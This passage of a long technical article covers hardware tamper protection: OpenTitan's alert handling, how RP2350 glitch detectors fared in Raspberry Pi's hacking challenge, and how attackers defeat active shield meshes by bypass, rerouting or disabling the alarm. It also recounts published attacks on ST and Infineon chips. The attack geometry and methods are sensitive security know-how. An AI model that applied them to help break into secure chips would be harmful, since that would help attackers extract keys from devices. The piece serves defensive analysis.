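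A second block, the sensor control, receives the alerts and forwards them to the chip's central alert handler. Under OpenTitan's *Sensor Control Technical Specification*, an alert can also wake the chip from sleep. In a 2023 version of the design, the analog block produced 11 kinds of alert event and the sensor control passed on two kinds of alert, according to Tock's *sensor_ctrl_regs.rs* (2023), a file of constants from an operating system for small chips.

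Each alert travels on two wires, one that goes high to signal an alarm and one that goes low. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* specifies that an alarm on either wire counts, because the timing of the sensors is imprecise and the two signals may not change together. This also makes the alert harder to silence, since an attacker must hold both wires at their quiet levels. Those levels are opposite, so a disturbance that pulls both wires the same way sets off an alarm. The drawback is that a defect in either wire could cause a false alarm.

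OpenTitan separates recoverable alerts from fatal ones. An alert may also be waiting when the chip starts, and the specification for the sensor block recommends four possible responses for the start-up code:

- carry on and leave the alert pending
- carry on and clear the alert
- record the alert in permanent memory and halt
- halt immediately

The manufacturer should be able to choose one of these responses for each alert and store the choice in one-time-programmable memory, which is meant to be permanent. The chip could then halt after an alert from a reliable sensor but keep running after one from a sensor that gives false alarms.

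Attackers can also target the settings that control a chip's response, since changing "halt" to "carry on" would defeat the sensor as effectively as cutting its wire. OpenTitan therefore recommends storing the settings redundantly and protecting the code that acts on them against fault injection. For chips in a test state, or returned to the maker for analysis, the start-up code carries on and leaves the alert pending, whatever the settings. Engineers need this to examine a faulty chip, but the protection then depends on attackers being unable to put a chip back into one of those states.

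### What the detectors on the RP2350 caught

Error rates for real sensors are even harder to find than their designs. The best public figures come from the RP2350, a general-purpose microcontroller that the British computer maker Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. It sells for about a dollar but has features previously found on more specialised chips, including a start-up process that accepts only software signed by the owner.

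IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI countermeasures* (2025) explains how the RP2350's four glitch detectors work. Each detector contains two latches, which are circuits that store one bit, and a logic gate that compares them. If a glitch flips only one latch, the gate raises the alarm immediately. If it flips both, a delay in the feedback path of one latch makes them differ at the next clock tick, which triggers the alarm. The detector catches glitches through errors in its own logic, which is similar to the logic it protects, rather than by measuring voltage. It therefore avoids the slow filters used in 1999.

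The detectors have four sensitivity levels. IOActive ran a simple counting loop on the chip, disturbed the supply voltage with glitches and recorded a success whenever the loop went wrong and no detector reacted. At the lowest level, where the detectors appeared to be off, almost 14% of glitches succeeded in the best run. The second level gave much the same result, and the detectors still caught nothing. At the third level the detectors began to work, but nearly 7% of glitches still succeeded. At the highest level the rate fell to about 1 in 625,000.

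IOActive's equipment could make about 30 attempts a second, so even at the highest level an attack took less than six hours on average to succeed. Those were ideal conditions, with full control of the chip, a precise timing signal and a test program that kept repeating the vulnerable instruction. With software defences added, IOActive thought a real attack by the same method might take several months.

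An attacker can try repeatedly because the alarm on the RP2350 only resets the chip. Erasing the secret when the alarm triggers would prevent this, but a detector at its highest sensitivity is also most likely to react to an ordinary disturbance in the power supply, which would then erase the secret when there was no attack.

### What went round them

When Raspberry Pi announced the chip, it offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and doubled the prize. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks, plus a fifth by Hextree, a security firm it had commissioned to evaluate the chip. The company paid the full $20,000 for each of the four.

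The participants later described the attacks together. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, a conference paper with almost the same title as the company's post, give the reasons why the glitch detectors missed two of the faults. The detectors did nothing to stop any of the five attacks:

| Attacker | Method | Why the detectors didn't help | Raspberry Pi's fix |
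|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the memory's separate power supply | They don't monitor that supply | New circuitry around the memory |
| Marius Muench | Supply-voltage glitch | Their calibration was for a 150 MHz clock, and the USB start-up code ran on a slower one | New start-up code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse through the back of the chip | The pulse affects only a small area | New start-up code |
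| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | They measure at fixed places, and the pulses act elsewhere | New start-up code |
| IOActive | Reading the memory cells with an ion beam | The method causes no fault | None, only advice on how to store secrets |

Of the five attacks, only Muench's used the kind of disturbance the detectors were built for. He made the chip skip one instruction so that it ran unsigned software. The detectors may work very well at 150 MHz, but that doesn't help when another part of the start-up process uses a different clock. The clock sensors of 1999 failed in a similar way. They worked at normal voltage but missed glitches when the voltage changed.

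Cullen's attack also defeated a second kind of sensor, the memory's own check against power failures. The chip read a known value close to every important setting and treated a wrong answer as a sign of trouble. When the power dropped just after such a check, the memory kept returning the last value it had read, which was the known value. The check had passed, and the chip then read that value as a setting, which happened to switch on processor cores and a debugging connection that the owner had permanently disabled. This let Cullen read the secret.

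Hextree's results are the most useful for judging the detectors because they come from an evaluation rather than a search for a single way in. At the highest sensitivity the detectors caught many voltage glitches, but Hextree found that they missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. Electromagnetic pulses did not trigger the detectors at all. Kömmerling and Kuhn had suggested in 1999 that a brief electric field next to a card might cause faults, but they had not fully explored the idea.

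Designers often protect important steps by doing them twice, so that an attacker needs two faults in a row. In IOActive's test, each fault had a 1 in 625,000 chance of escaping the detectors. At that rate, getting two in a row would take more than 400 years at 30 attempts a second. Hextree's attack needed two faults, and electromagnetic pulses produced both with reasonable reliability. The 400-year estimate applies only to methods that the detectors can register. The chip Hextree attacked also inserted random delays to make faults harder to time, but Hextree found that an attacker could measure these delays from outside.

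### What Raspberry Pi changed

Afterwards, Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimates of how effective the glitch detectors were, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row, and how expensive and complex laser attacks are. Courdesses had built his own laser equipment on a limited budget.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, and stopped making the original. The A4 has new start-up code, which fixes three of the five weaknesses and adds more defences against faults, and new circuitry around the memory, which fixes Cullen's. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists no change to the glitch detectors. The company changed only the metal wiring, which is cheaper than redesigning the whole chip but rules out adding transistors. Fixing the exploited code was also a more certain improvement than a better detector, which would still have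 missed the laser.

IOActive's attack remains possible on the A4. It recovers the combined value of two neighbouring memory cells, and might recover each one separately with more work. Raspberry Pi advises storing each secret bit as a pair of opposite bits, so that a 0 and a 1 give the same result under the attack in its current form, and spreading each key over a larger block of data.

A second laser attack has since succeeded against the revised chip. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) reported that Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had restored the debugging connection on an A4 after it was permanently disabled, and had then read a secret from the memory. The researchers found the part of the chip that controls debugging with a microscope that detects the faint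 light transistors emit, then fired a laser at two nearby positions. The attack destroys the chip's package and requires about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. The equipment can be reused, and a secret can be worth far more than the one-dollar chip that holds it.

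## How can a circuit edit defeat a mesh without raising the alarm?

The glitch detectors on the RP2350 missed attacks that didn't disturb what they measured. A mesh has the same weakness, since an attacker sets off no alarm if he alters the chip but not the bits that reach the comparator. A circuit edit can do this in three ways. In a bypass, the attacker reaches the target through a hole that severs no mesh wire. In rerouting, he gives a mesh signal a new path and removes the part of the mesh it no longer uses. In disabling, he edits the circuit that drives the mesh, checks it or reports the result.

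| Route | What the shield lacks | What the attacker must first learn | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Wires thin and close enough to stop a narrow hole | Where the target wire runs | A finer mesh, or a second layer of wires crossing the first |
| Rerouting | Wires that nobody can match up | Also which pieces of mesh carry the same signal | Many separate signals, laid out irregularly |
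| Disabling | An alarm that always takes effect | Also how the shield's control circuit works | Several alarm paths, and a test at every start |

### Bypass: a hole that fits between the wires

The deeper a hole the attacker mills, the wider it has to be. Engineers describe this limit with the aspect ratio, the hole's depth divided by its diameter. If the target lies D below the mesh and the attacker's beam achieves an aspect ratio of R, the hole is D/R wide where it passes through the mesh.

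The attacker's best position is midway between two mesh wires. Suppose each wire has width w and the gap between them is s. The edge of the hole has to move out by s/2 to touch a wire and by another w to cut all the way through it. The hole therefore severs the wires only if its radius reaches s/2 + w, which means that

D/R ≥ s + 2w.

If the hole is any narrower, some metal remains in both wires and the bits can still get through.

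If the target lies 5 µm below the mesh and the attacker's hole has an aspect ratio of 8.3, the hole is about 0.6 µm wide. In a mesh with wires and gaps of 0.4 µm, a hole centered on a gap must be 1.2 µm wide to sever a wire, so the attacker gets through easily. In a mesh with wires and gaps of 0.1 µm, 0.3 µm is enough. The attacker's hole severs the two nearest wires and cuts about halfway into the next two, and the comparator soon detects a mismatch. When the wires and gaps are equal, they must be about 0.2 µm or less to stop this attacker.

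On the coarser mesh, the attacker hardly needs to aim. A hole severs a wire only if it covers the wire's whole width. If the hole's width D/R is between w and s + 2w, this happens at a fraction (D/R − w)/(w + s) of all positions. Here the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so three quarters of randomly placed holes would sever no wire. Designers call the part of a target wire that an attacker can reach in this way its exposed area.

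Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues derived the same limit with a small correction in *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (2016). A milled hole narrows towards the bottom and has to be wide enough at the underside of the mesh wire, so it must be slightly wider at the top. For a wire 0.25 µm thick and an aspect ratio of 8.3, the difference is 0.03 µm.

The aspect ratio itself is less certain. Kömmerling and Kuhn gave 12 in 1999. Shi and colleagues gave 8.3 for the best machines, and *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) gave about 10, although both cite the same 2014 paper. At 12, the hole in the example would be 0.4 µm wide and the mesh would need wires of about 0.14 µm. But the attacker also has to fill the hole with metal to make contact with the target, and according to Wang and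 colleagues, the aspect ratio for filling is far lower than for milling.

Bypass requires less knowledge than the other routes. The attacker has to find the target wire, usually by taking apart another chip of the same type, but he can ignore the shield's signals. If the mesh wires run in the same direction as the wiring underneath, they can even help him find the target, because he can measure his position against them. Laying the mesh at 45 degrees to that wiring prevents this.

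### What a tilted hole changes

An attacker can also tilt the hole, so that it passes the top and the bottom of a mesh wire at slightly different places. The hole severs the wire only where it removes the wire's full thickness, so a hole that leans across the wires fully cuts a narrower strip. Shi and colleagues calculated that the best angle reduces the strip's width by 8% at an aspect ratio of 5 and by almost 13% at 10.

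Tilting the hole makes little difference to either mesh in the example. At an aspect ratio of 8.3, the strip shrinks from 0.6 µm to a little over 0.5 µm, still far wider than the 0.3 µm that is enough to sever the fine mesh. The tilt would matter only for a mesh close to the limit, where the wires would have to be about 0.18 µm wide instead of 0.2 µm. It may help an attacker more by letting the hole reach a target directly beneath a mesh wire, where a vertical hole would have to go through the wire.

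In 2018, Shi, Wang and colleagues showed in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks* that a hole tilted along the mesh wires cuts a wider strip than a vertical one. In their simulations, tilting the hole straight across the wires was always best for the attacker. Two layers of mesh wires at right angles remove this advantage, because a hole tilted across one layer is tilted along the other.

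Two layers of parallel wires, with the second layer's wires under the first layer's gaps, aren't as good. They stop narrower vertical holes than either layer could alone, but an attacker who drills at the right angle can go through the gaps in both, and the pair then protects no better than its best single layer. Three staggered layers sometimes did worse than two, because the designers had positioned the third to stop vertical holes.

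### How much an ordinary shield leaves exposed

A designer can use this geometry to calculate how exposed a chip is before manufacturing it. For each wire that carries a secret, a 2016 program by Shi and colleagues marks all the positions where the centre of a hole would sever a wire above it. The unmarked area is exposed. They tested the program on the layout of OpenSPARC T1, an open-source processor core, using a library of design rules for 32-nanometre chips.

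Without a mesh, only the chip's ordinary wiring was in the attacker's way. At an aspect ratio of 10, the attacker could reach 82% of the area of 5,000 signals that ran on the fourth metal layer or below. For 128 very long signals, which resemble the buses that attackers usually want, the figure was 89%.

Shi and colleagues then added a mesh in the topmost layer, with wires and gaps of 2 µm, the narrowest that the design rules allowed there, and scored the long signals again:

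| Attacker's aspect ratio | Pieces of wire that gained nothing from the mesh | Area still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 79% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 82% |
| 7 | 19.5% | 85% |
| 8 | 45.9% | 87% |
| 9 and 10 | 100% | 89% |

At aspect ratios of 9 and above, the mesh gave practically no protection. Judging by the formula, the likely reason is that a hole narrower than a mesh wire can't sever that wire wherever it lands, and with wires 2 µm wide the hole doesn't have to be especially narrow. Even at an aspect ratio of 5, where nearly every piece of wire gained some protection, the attacker could still choose from 79% of the area.

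The result depends on the mesh being in the top layer. Moving it down to finer wires also brings it closer to the target, so the hole is narrower when it passes the mesh. The 2019 model shows how these effects trade off. It also considers a more careful attacker, who keeps a safe distance from the mesh wires instead of merely leaving them unsevered. The table gives the highest aspect ratio at which a mesh in one layer still stops him:

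| Mesh in metal layer | 32 nm, target in layer 1 | 32 nm, target in layer 4 | 90 nm, target in layer 1 | 90 nm, target in layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (top) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Wang and colleagues calculated these figures for two libraries of design rules. Only one of the twenty exceeds 8.3. A mesh in layer 4 would protect layer 1 up to an aspect ratio of about 13 in the 32-nanometre library, but would leave layer 4 and everything above it uncovered.

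The 0.6 µm hole in the worked example is wider than the coarse mesh's 0.4 µm gap, so it cuts into the wires on both sides. To avoid touching them, the attacker would need a better beam, with an aspect ratio above 12.5 even with no margin for error. A purely digital shield doesn't require this precision, because a partly cut wire still carries its bits if enough metal is left. An analog shield might, because a partial cut slows the signal. This is a good argument for the combined shield that Briais and colleagues suggested.

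Wang and colleagues also scored a complete chip, with a processor and an encryption unit, at an aspect ratio of up to 10. The data bus was the most exposed target because it is long and more than half of it runs in the top three layers. The wires carrying the encryption key were the least exposed because they are short and run in low layers. The researchers then covered the key wires with nine different meshes. The best, a crossed pair in layers 6 and 7, still left a considerable area exposed, and they concluded that active shields are not very efficient.

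That conclusion depends partly on the design rules. In the 32-nanometre library, the wires of layer 6 are 0.056 µm wide but repeat only every 0.608 µm, nearly eleven times their width. A manufacturing process that allowed denser wires would score much better. Wang and colleagues warn that a technology's vulnerability can't be judged without its specific design rules, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a commercial chip. The models also favour the attacker in some ways. They assume he knows the whole layout, and Shi and colleagues note that a real hole would probably be wider than the models assume, to give the probe a reliable connection.

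### Rerouting: shortening the mesh

A finer mesh stops the narrow hole, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can add wires. The simplest mesh is one long wire that runs back and forth across the chip. In the drawing, `#` marks two short links that the attacker adds, and the dots mark wire that he can then remove:

```
Before                       After

in  ----------------+        in  -------#.........
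                    |                   #
    +---------------+            +------#.........
    |                            |
    +---------------+            +------#.........
                    |                   #
out ----------------+        out -------#.........
```

The signal used to travel to the right-hand edge and back twice. It now turns back at each link, so the comparator no longer needs the right half of the mesh. The same bits arrive after a slightly shorter delay, which a digital comparator isn't designed to detect. The attacker can remove that half of the mesh and make a hole there as wide as he likes, so he doesn't need a beam with a high aspect ratio.

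An attacker can shorten the mesh without raising the alarm because neighbouring lines belong to the same wire, and the attacker can see this under a microscope. Briais and colleagues illustrate the attack with photographs of a real chip on which the area beneath the shortened mesh is unprotected.

If every line carries its own signal, the attacker can't link neighbours, since they would deliver each other's bits. He has to take each line around the area separately. On the mesh's own layer the other lines are in the way, so the new wires have to go over the top, with a vertical connection at each end. Wang and colleagues worked out how much wiring this takes for different meshes. The unit of length is the pitch, the distance from one mesh wire to the next. For a window ten pitches square, their formulas give:

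| Mesh | Vertical connections | New wires | Total length of new wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snaking wire | 0 | 5 | 5 pitches |
| Parallel wires in one layer | 20 | 10 | 230 pitches |
| Two layers | 60 | 30 | 1,190 pitches |

The work grows in proportion to the width of the window for a snaking wire, and roughly with the square of the width for separate parallel wires. These formulas are approximate. For a window of three pitches in a single parallel layer, they give 18 pitches of new wire, but the researchers' drawn example has 14.

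In the fine mesh from the bypass example, with its 0.2 µm pitch, the window would be only 2 µm square and the 230 pitches of new wire would total only 46 µm. An attacker could manage with a smaller window. A parallel mesh therefore makes rerouting slower and riskier, but doesn't prevent it if the mesh lines are easy to follow.

Briais and colleagues describe their random layout, which makes the lines harder to trace, as a kind of security by obscurity. Wang and colleagues add that it protects no better than a regular two-layer mesh against an attacker who already has the design.

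The scores for the complete chip reverse the order of the targets, because the key wires, which were hardest to bypass, needed the least new wire to uncover by rerouting. Beneath the single-layer mesh in layer 6, uncovering all the key wires took 247 new wires totalling 93 mm, while the data bus took 1,070 wires totalling 1.7 metres. No attacker would lay that much wire with an ion beam, or need to, since one contact on each line is enough and a long line offers more places to make it. The totals are useful for comparing meshes, but they exaggerate the work of an actual attack and probably overstate how safe the bus is.

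Gao, Biswas and colleagues (2024) address part of this problem in *Detour-RS*. They criticise the 2019 measure as a theoretical estimate because it assumes that every mesh wire lies in its ideal position. Their program searches for the shortest detours on the actual layout. Its results agree with the 2019 measure that two layers are better than one and that crossed layers are better than parallel ones. An attacker who must reach several targets without overlapping detours needs nearly 50% more new wire than if each detour were independent. Exposure also varies greatly between wires. Among three example wires, the attacker could reach 49% of one, 40% of another and none of the third.

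### Disabling: one wire that answers for all the others

The third route is to disable the alarm itself, so the quality of the mesh doesn't matter. A shield may have thousands of wires with a comparator on each, but in the simplest design the comparators' results merge into a single alarm wire. If that wire is at 0 when there is no tampering, an attacker who connects it to ground keeps it at 0 even when a comparator detects a problem. Shi and colleagues describe this attack and cite a 2009 conference talk that reported it as successful.

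A mesh is inactive while the chip is unpowered, so an attacker can cut through it and then cut the alarm wire beneath it. When he switches the chip on, the comparators detect the damage, but the alarm never reaches the processor or the circuit that erases the keys. This attack therefore doesn't require a narrow hole, a map of the mesh signals or any knowledge of the random bits.

An attacker can also tamper with the comparators' input by feeding the correct bits into a mesh wire at some point along its length. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that he can then cut the wire anywhere before that point without raising the alarm. An unpredictable pattern makes this attack harder but doesn't protect the alarm wire.

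Disabling a mesh requires reverse engineering, whereas bypassing it requires only the position of the target. The attacker has to find the control circuit among the chip's other logic and understand it well enough to know which wire to change and what value to give it. In some designs he can force the value with a laser instead of an edit, but Shi and colleagues point out that he still has to know where to aim.

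Adding more alarm paths increases the number of edits an attacker must make. OpenTitan sends each alert over a pair of wires that rest at opposite levels, so silencing it takes two edits. If each edit works 90% of the time, an attack that needs ten edits succeeds about 35% of the time, and one that needs twenty succeeds about 12% of the time. Extra paths require extra edits only if they stay separate until they reach the circuit that stops the processor or erases the keys. If two alarm wires meet in one logic gate, the attacker can edit just the wire at the gate's output.

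The start-up test described earlier, which the chip passes only if the alarm fires, detects an edit that simply connects the alarm wire to ground. But an attacker who understands more of the circuit and makes more edits may be able to force the test result too. Shi and colleagues suggest burying the shield's control and alarm wires under ordinary signal wires. An attacker digging down to them would then risk breaking something the chip needs, and would have to work out which wires he could safely cut.

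None of the four published designs in a 2016 comparison (an analog shield, a random mesh, a mesh driven by a cipher and the probe attempt detector) protected against disabling.

### Comparing the routes

A shield is only as strong as the easiest way to defeat it. Shi and colleagues proposed estimating how long each known technique would take, then adding up the times of the fastest technique for each part of the attack. To assess a chip against poorer attackers, the designer repeats the calculation without the techniques they can't afford. A very fine mesh makes the time for a bypass practically infinite, but the total remains finite because the attacker can disable the shield instead.

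Attackers usually try bypass first because it leaves the shield intact and takes the least work. They turn to rerouting when the mesh is too fine for their beam. If a design prevents both, they may disable the shield instead, though nobody has quantified this effect. Wang and colleagues left disabling, tilted holes and access through the back of the chip out of their model. A good score for exposed area and rerouting therefore shows only that two kinds of attack are difficult, and the real protection may be much lower.

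One defence that doesn't depend on the mesh is to split every secret bit into t + 1 pieces and have the circuit compute with the pieces. Anyone with t or fewer pieces learns nothing, so the attacker needs t + 1 probes in the same clock cycle. The extra circuitry grows with the square of t, which Wang and colleagues consider prohibitive. They add that an attacker with an ion beam can place many probes at once, and can attack the source of the random bits used for the splitting.

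Another is to detect the ion beam, which all three routes rely on. The beam leaves electric charge on the chip's surface, even when the attacker uses it only to navigate. In 2012, Helfmeier, Boit and Kerst proposed small sensors that collect this charge and store it until the chip next starts. Unlike the mesh, such a sensor would record an attack on an unpowered chip. According to Wang and colleagues, the sensors would have to be extremely sensitive, and it isn't clear how well they would work despite noise and temperature changes. An attacker might also be able to restore the original charge before switching the chip on.

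## Which real chips have been opened despite their shields?

Few people have publicly described bypassing a specific commercial chip's shield, and most of those who did left out the details needed to check their work. Their accounts still show what weaknesses the chips had and roughly how much time and money the attackers spent.

### Pay-TV cards and the ST16SF48A

DirecTV's 1997 P2 card had a mesh over the read-only memory (ROM) that held its program. According to *Reverse Engineering Techniques for Hardware Security Analysis*, a student thesis, pirates used an ion beam to reach the program. They then exploited its routines to copy out the EEPROM, the rewritable memory where a smartcard keeps its own data. The thesis is a later retelling and doesn't give the time or cost of the attack.

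Two years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn published photographs of meshes with flaws. One chip they named was the ST16SF48A, an ST smartcard processor and one of the few with a mesh at the time. As mentioned earlier, its bus extended past the edge of the mesh. The extension was redundant, so the designers could have left it out.

A second photograph shows a mesh in which every other line was connected to power or ground at one end and to nothing at the other, so no circuit at the far end could detect a cut. Some of the lines also powered the circuits below, so the attacker had to leave those intact but could cut others with a laser and probe the bus underneath. If the lines and gaps are equally wide, removing one line leaves an opening three times as wide as a normal gap.

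Kömmerling and Kuhn thought the most serious flaw was that the alarm only set a flag and left the erasing to software. They don't name the chip with this flaw or the one with the open-ended lines, so the ST16SF48A may not have had all three flaws.

Exploiting these flaws did not require an ion beam. A new probing workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a laser cutter cost about the same. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could assemble all the equipment second-hand for less than $10,000. They also photographed an ion-beam bypass on an unnamed chip, in which a metal-filled hole ran between two mesh lines down to a bus line. They don't say how long any of this took or what data they read from the ST16SF48A.

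Even so, they counted meshes among the more effective obstacles to probing. A mesh hides the circuits below it, and its pattern stays visible in the lower layers as an attacker strips the chip, which makes the wiring harder to reconstruct.

### An ST mesh opened without an ion beam

Much of what is public about later ST meshes comes from Christopher Tarnovsky, an American who spent ten years at the pay-TV security company NDS, working against piracy, among other things. He then ran Flylogic Engineering, a small company that analysed the security of chips. Tarnovsky (2008), in *Security Failures In Secure Devices*, a set of conference slides, distinguished four generations of ST mesh:

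| Generation | Construction | Effect of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ground plane with a checkerboard of holes | None |
| 2 | Snaking wire tied to the supply voltage, between grounded lines | The processor stops |
| 3 | Same as generation 2 | The chip erases its EEPROM |
| 4 | Snaking wire driven by a circuit on the opposite side of the chip | The chip erases its EEPROM |

ST made the response harsher, but from the second generation on, the mesh was still a single monitored wire. The mesh does not merely set a flag for software to read in any of the four generations. Kömmerling and Kuhn may therefore have found that flaw in another maker's chip, or the two accounts may disagree.

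IOActive's *AND Gates in logic* (2007), a page of posts from Flylogic's old blog, contains Flylogic's claim to have broken an ST mesh. The chip was an ST16601, a 1994 design with one layer of ordinary metal wiring. Flylogic's specimen dated from 1997, had 0.9 µm features and carried the second-generation mesh. Flylogic wrote that it had opened the mesh without an ion beam, reached the bus and probed it while the chip kept running. It said everything it used had been available to an average hacker in the 1990s and cost less than $100. It also claimed to be the only laboratory that could open ST meshes at will, and to have done so on chips with features as small as 0.18 µm.

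Flylogic called the method "magic" and refused to describe it. A few weeks earlier, the same blog had described a way to etch away selected spots on a chip while leaving the rest fully working, and said this was important for getting past meshes. Flylogic may have used this on the ST16601, but it didn't say so. The $100 presumably doesn't include the microscope and probing needles. The post also leaves out how long the work took and what data came off the bus.

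The claim is believable because ST's design ties the shield wire to the supply voltage, and an attacker would not have to imitate a changing signal. But I know of no outside confirmation, so the claim is weaker evidence than a photograph.

In October 2007 Flylogic also took apart the iKey 2032, a USB token that SafeNet sold for logging in to networks and signing e-mail. The token contained a Philips smartcard chip with a mesh over its ROM. Flylogic opened a large hole in this mesh, and the processor kept working normally, probably because no circuit was monitoring the wires. Flylogic read the software of an ordinary controller in the same token but didn't claim to have read anything from the Philips chip.

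### Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon SLE66

In February 2010 Tarnovsky told the Black Hat security conference near Washington that he had read data from inside a chip in Infineon's SLE66 family. Infineon used the same design for its Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips on computer motherboards that store keys, including those for disk encryption such as Microsoft's BitLocker. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, as many as 100 million PCs and servers contained a TPM, counting all manufacturers, and related Infineon chips were in Xbox 360 consoles, satellite TV equipment and smartphones.

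The SLE66 was much better protected than the ST16601. Its mesh of four separate conductors filled a fourth metal layer above three layers of ordinary wiring. Infineon advertised that its TPM sent a continuous stream of random data through the shield. The chip also encrypted its memories, had light sensors, and ran software containing traps for intruders. Tarnovsky praised the chip and compared its inside to Fort Knox.

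Redmondmag's *Black Hat* has the clearest account of the attack. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and destroyed many of them to learn how they were built. He stripped them layer by layer, photographed each layer and overlaid the images in Photoshop to plan a path through an intact chip. He also worked out which mesh wires belonged to the same circuit. He then used an ion beam to bridge those circuits, which rerouted the mesh signals, and to make holes 3 µm wide in the area the signals no longer crossed. He then placed needles on the data bus.

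Tarnovsky got around the memory encryption by targeting the bus inside the processor core, beyond the decryption circuit. He had already marked the unencrypted bus on an earlier SLE66 chip in his 2008 slides.

CBS News reported that he dissolved the layers of mesh to expose the core. That probably describes the chips he took apart to photograph, because Redmondmag reported that a broken mesh would disable the chip.

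### How long six months really was

Most reports said the attack had taken six months, although Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gave about nine. A year later Tarnovsky's company divided up the six months in IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), another post from the Flylogic blog. Four months had gone on obstacles that any chip with features below 200 nanometres presents, and only about two on analysing the SLE66. Combined with the time that Redmondmag reported for later chips, this gives:

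| Stage | Time | When an attacker has to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to work on chips below 200 nm | 4 months | Not for similar chips |
| Analysing the SLE66 | About 2 months | For each new design |
| Opening another SLE66 | 6 or 7 hours | For each chip |

The general obstacles were mostly electrical and mechanical. For example, a needle touching a wire disturbs a running chip, and cutting through metal layers without causing a short is hard. Flylogic said the same solutions would work on competing smartcard chips, and named several product lines.

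The press figure was right, but Tarnovsky spent most of that time learning a skill. He told Wilson at the conference that the delay was mainly due to his own learning rather than anything the vendors had done. The shield isn't on the list of general obstacles, so it presumably accounted for only part of the two months of analysis. But someone without his ten years in pay-TV security and his earlier work on the SLE66 family would probably need longer than two months.

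These figures are approximate. The post misdates the conference talk by a year, and nobody has explained Wilson's nine-month figure, which may include preparation that the other reports left out.

Flylogic also listed the chip's weaknesses, including the "lack of penalty" for opening the active shield, which agrees with the 2010 mesh comparison. The chip also always started up on an external clock, and its design went back to a version from around 1998. Flylogic did note that the mesh covered the chip consistently and that the memory encryption was powerful if programmers used it properly.

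### What it cost and what came out

Reports disagree about what the attack's widely cited $200,000 cost covered. Redmondmag described it as the commercial cost of the reverse engineering, while IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* described it as the cost of the laboratory equipment alone. Tarnovsky told Wilson that microscope time cost $350 an hour. At that rate, the six or seven hours needed for each further chip would cost at most about $2,450, plus the cost of needles and spoiled chips.

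Tarnovsky said he had read almost all of the code from a TPM, had copied data from the licensing chips used in products such as the Xbox 360, and could get every key and secret on these chips. The headline of *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010), from the news site The H, slightly overstates the article, which mentions only one specific key, the licence key of an Xbox 360. Getting that key took him another six hours. None of the reports describes him taking a disk-encryption key from a particular computer's TPM, though someone who can read the bus while the chip uses a key should be able to do it.

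Outsiders can check very little of this. The slides for the talk, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010), only outline the steps. Tarnovsky showed the audience some of the code but told The H that he didn't intend to publish the details. Infineon, however, didn't dispute that the attack worked.

### Infineon's reply and the chip's certificates

According to Tarnovsky, Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible, then stopped answering after he sent video and code. But Joerg Borchert, a vice president in the company's chip card and security division, told CBS News that Infineon had known this type of attack was possible when it tested the chips. Independent tests had found that the attack required a great deal of skill, so the risk was "manageable", and an attacker would gain access to only one computer.

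According to The H, Peter Laackmann, another Infineon executive, told heise Security that Infineon didn't advertise TPMs as uncrackable, and that its own researchers had apparently carried out such an attack some time before. He also said that the product family was obsolete and that the cracked processor was intended only for smartcards.

Borchert's argument about one computer holds if each TPM contains only its own computer's keys. It fails for pay-TV and for game accessories that share a secret. The program code is also the same on every chip of a given version, so an attacker needs to read it only once. In their 2011 talk *Reviving smart card analysis*, Tarnovsky and Nohl made the same point about a payment system that uses identical chips in its cards and terminals. An attacker who extracts a card's keys can clone that card, but a terminal's keys may let him clone every card in the country.

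Laackmann's description of the chips as obsolete is harder to reconcile with the dates. On 19 November 2009, 75 days before the talk, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2009), renewed its certificate for a group of chips that included the SLE66CLX360PE, the model The H named. The evaluation followed Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing security products, and reached level EAL5 with the standard's highest grade for resistance to attack. The evaluators reused some results from a 2008 evaluation. On 8 December, Infineon (2009) announced that its TPM was the first to pass the certification programme of the Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard. CESG, the British government's information security authority, had also approved it for data classified as RESTRICTED.

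Infineon's TPM was certified at EAL4+ with "moderate" resistance, a lower level than the smartcard chips. If Laackmann was right that Tarnovsky had cracked a smartcard processor, Tarnovsky had cracked the chip with the stronger certificate.

The certificate and the attack can both be genuine, because evaluators score how much effort an attack takes and don't certify that it is impossible. If Infineon's researchers had already succeeded, the evaluators may have known and decided that the attack was difficult enough for the chip to be certified. Flylogic thought certification meant little against an attacker with current tools. Its example was an ST23 smartcard chip that had recently reached EAL6+ with mesh wires almost 1 µm wide and 1 to 2 µm apart. By the formula in the previous section, a hole centred between such wires doesn't sever any wire until it is about 3 µm wide. At an aspect ratio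 of 8.3, a hole that size could be almost 25 µm deep, which is more than enough to pass through all of a smartcard chip's wiring.

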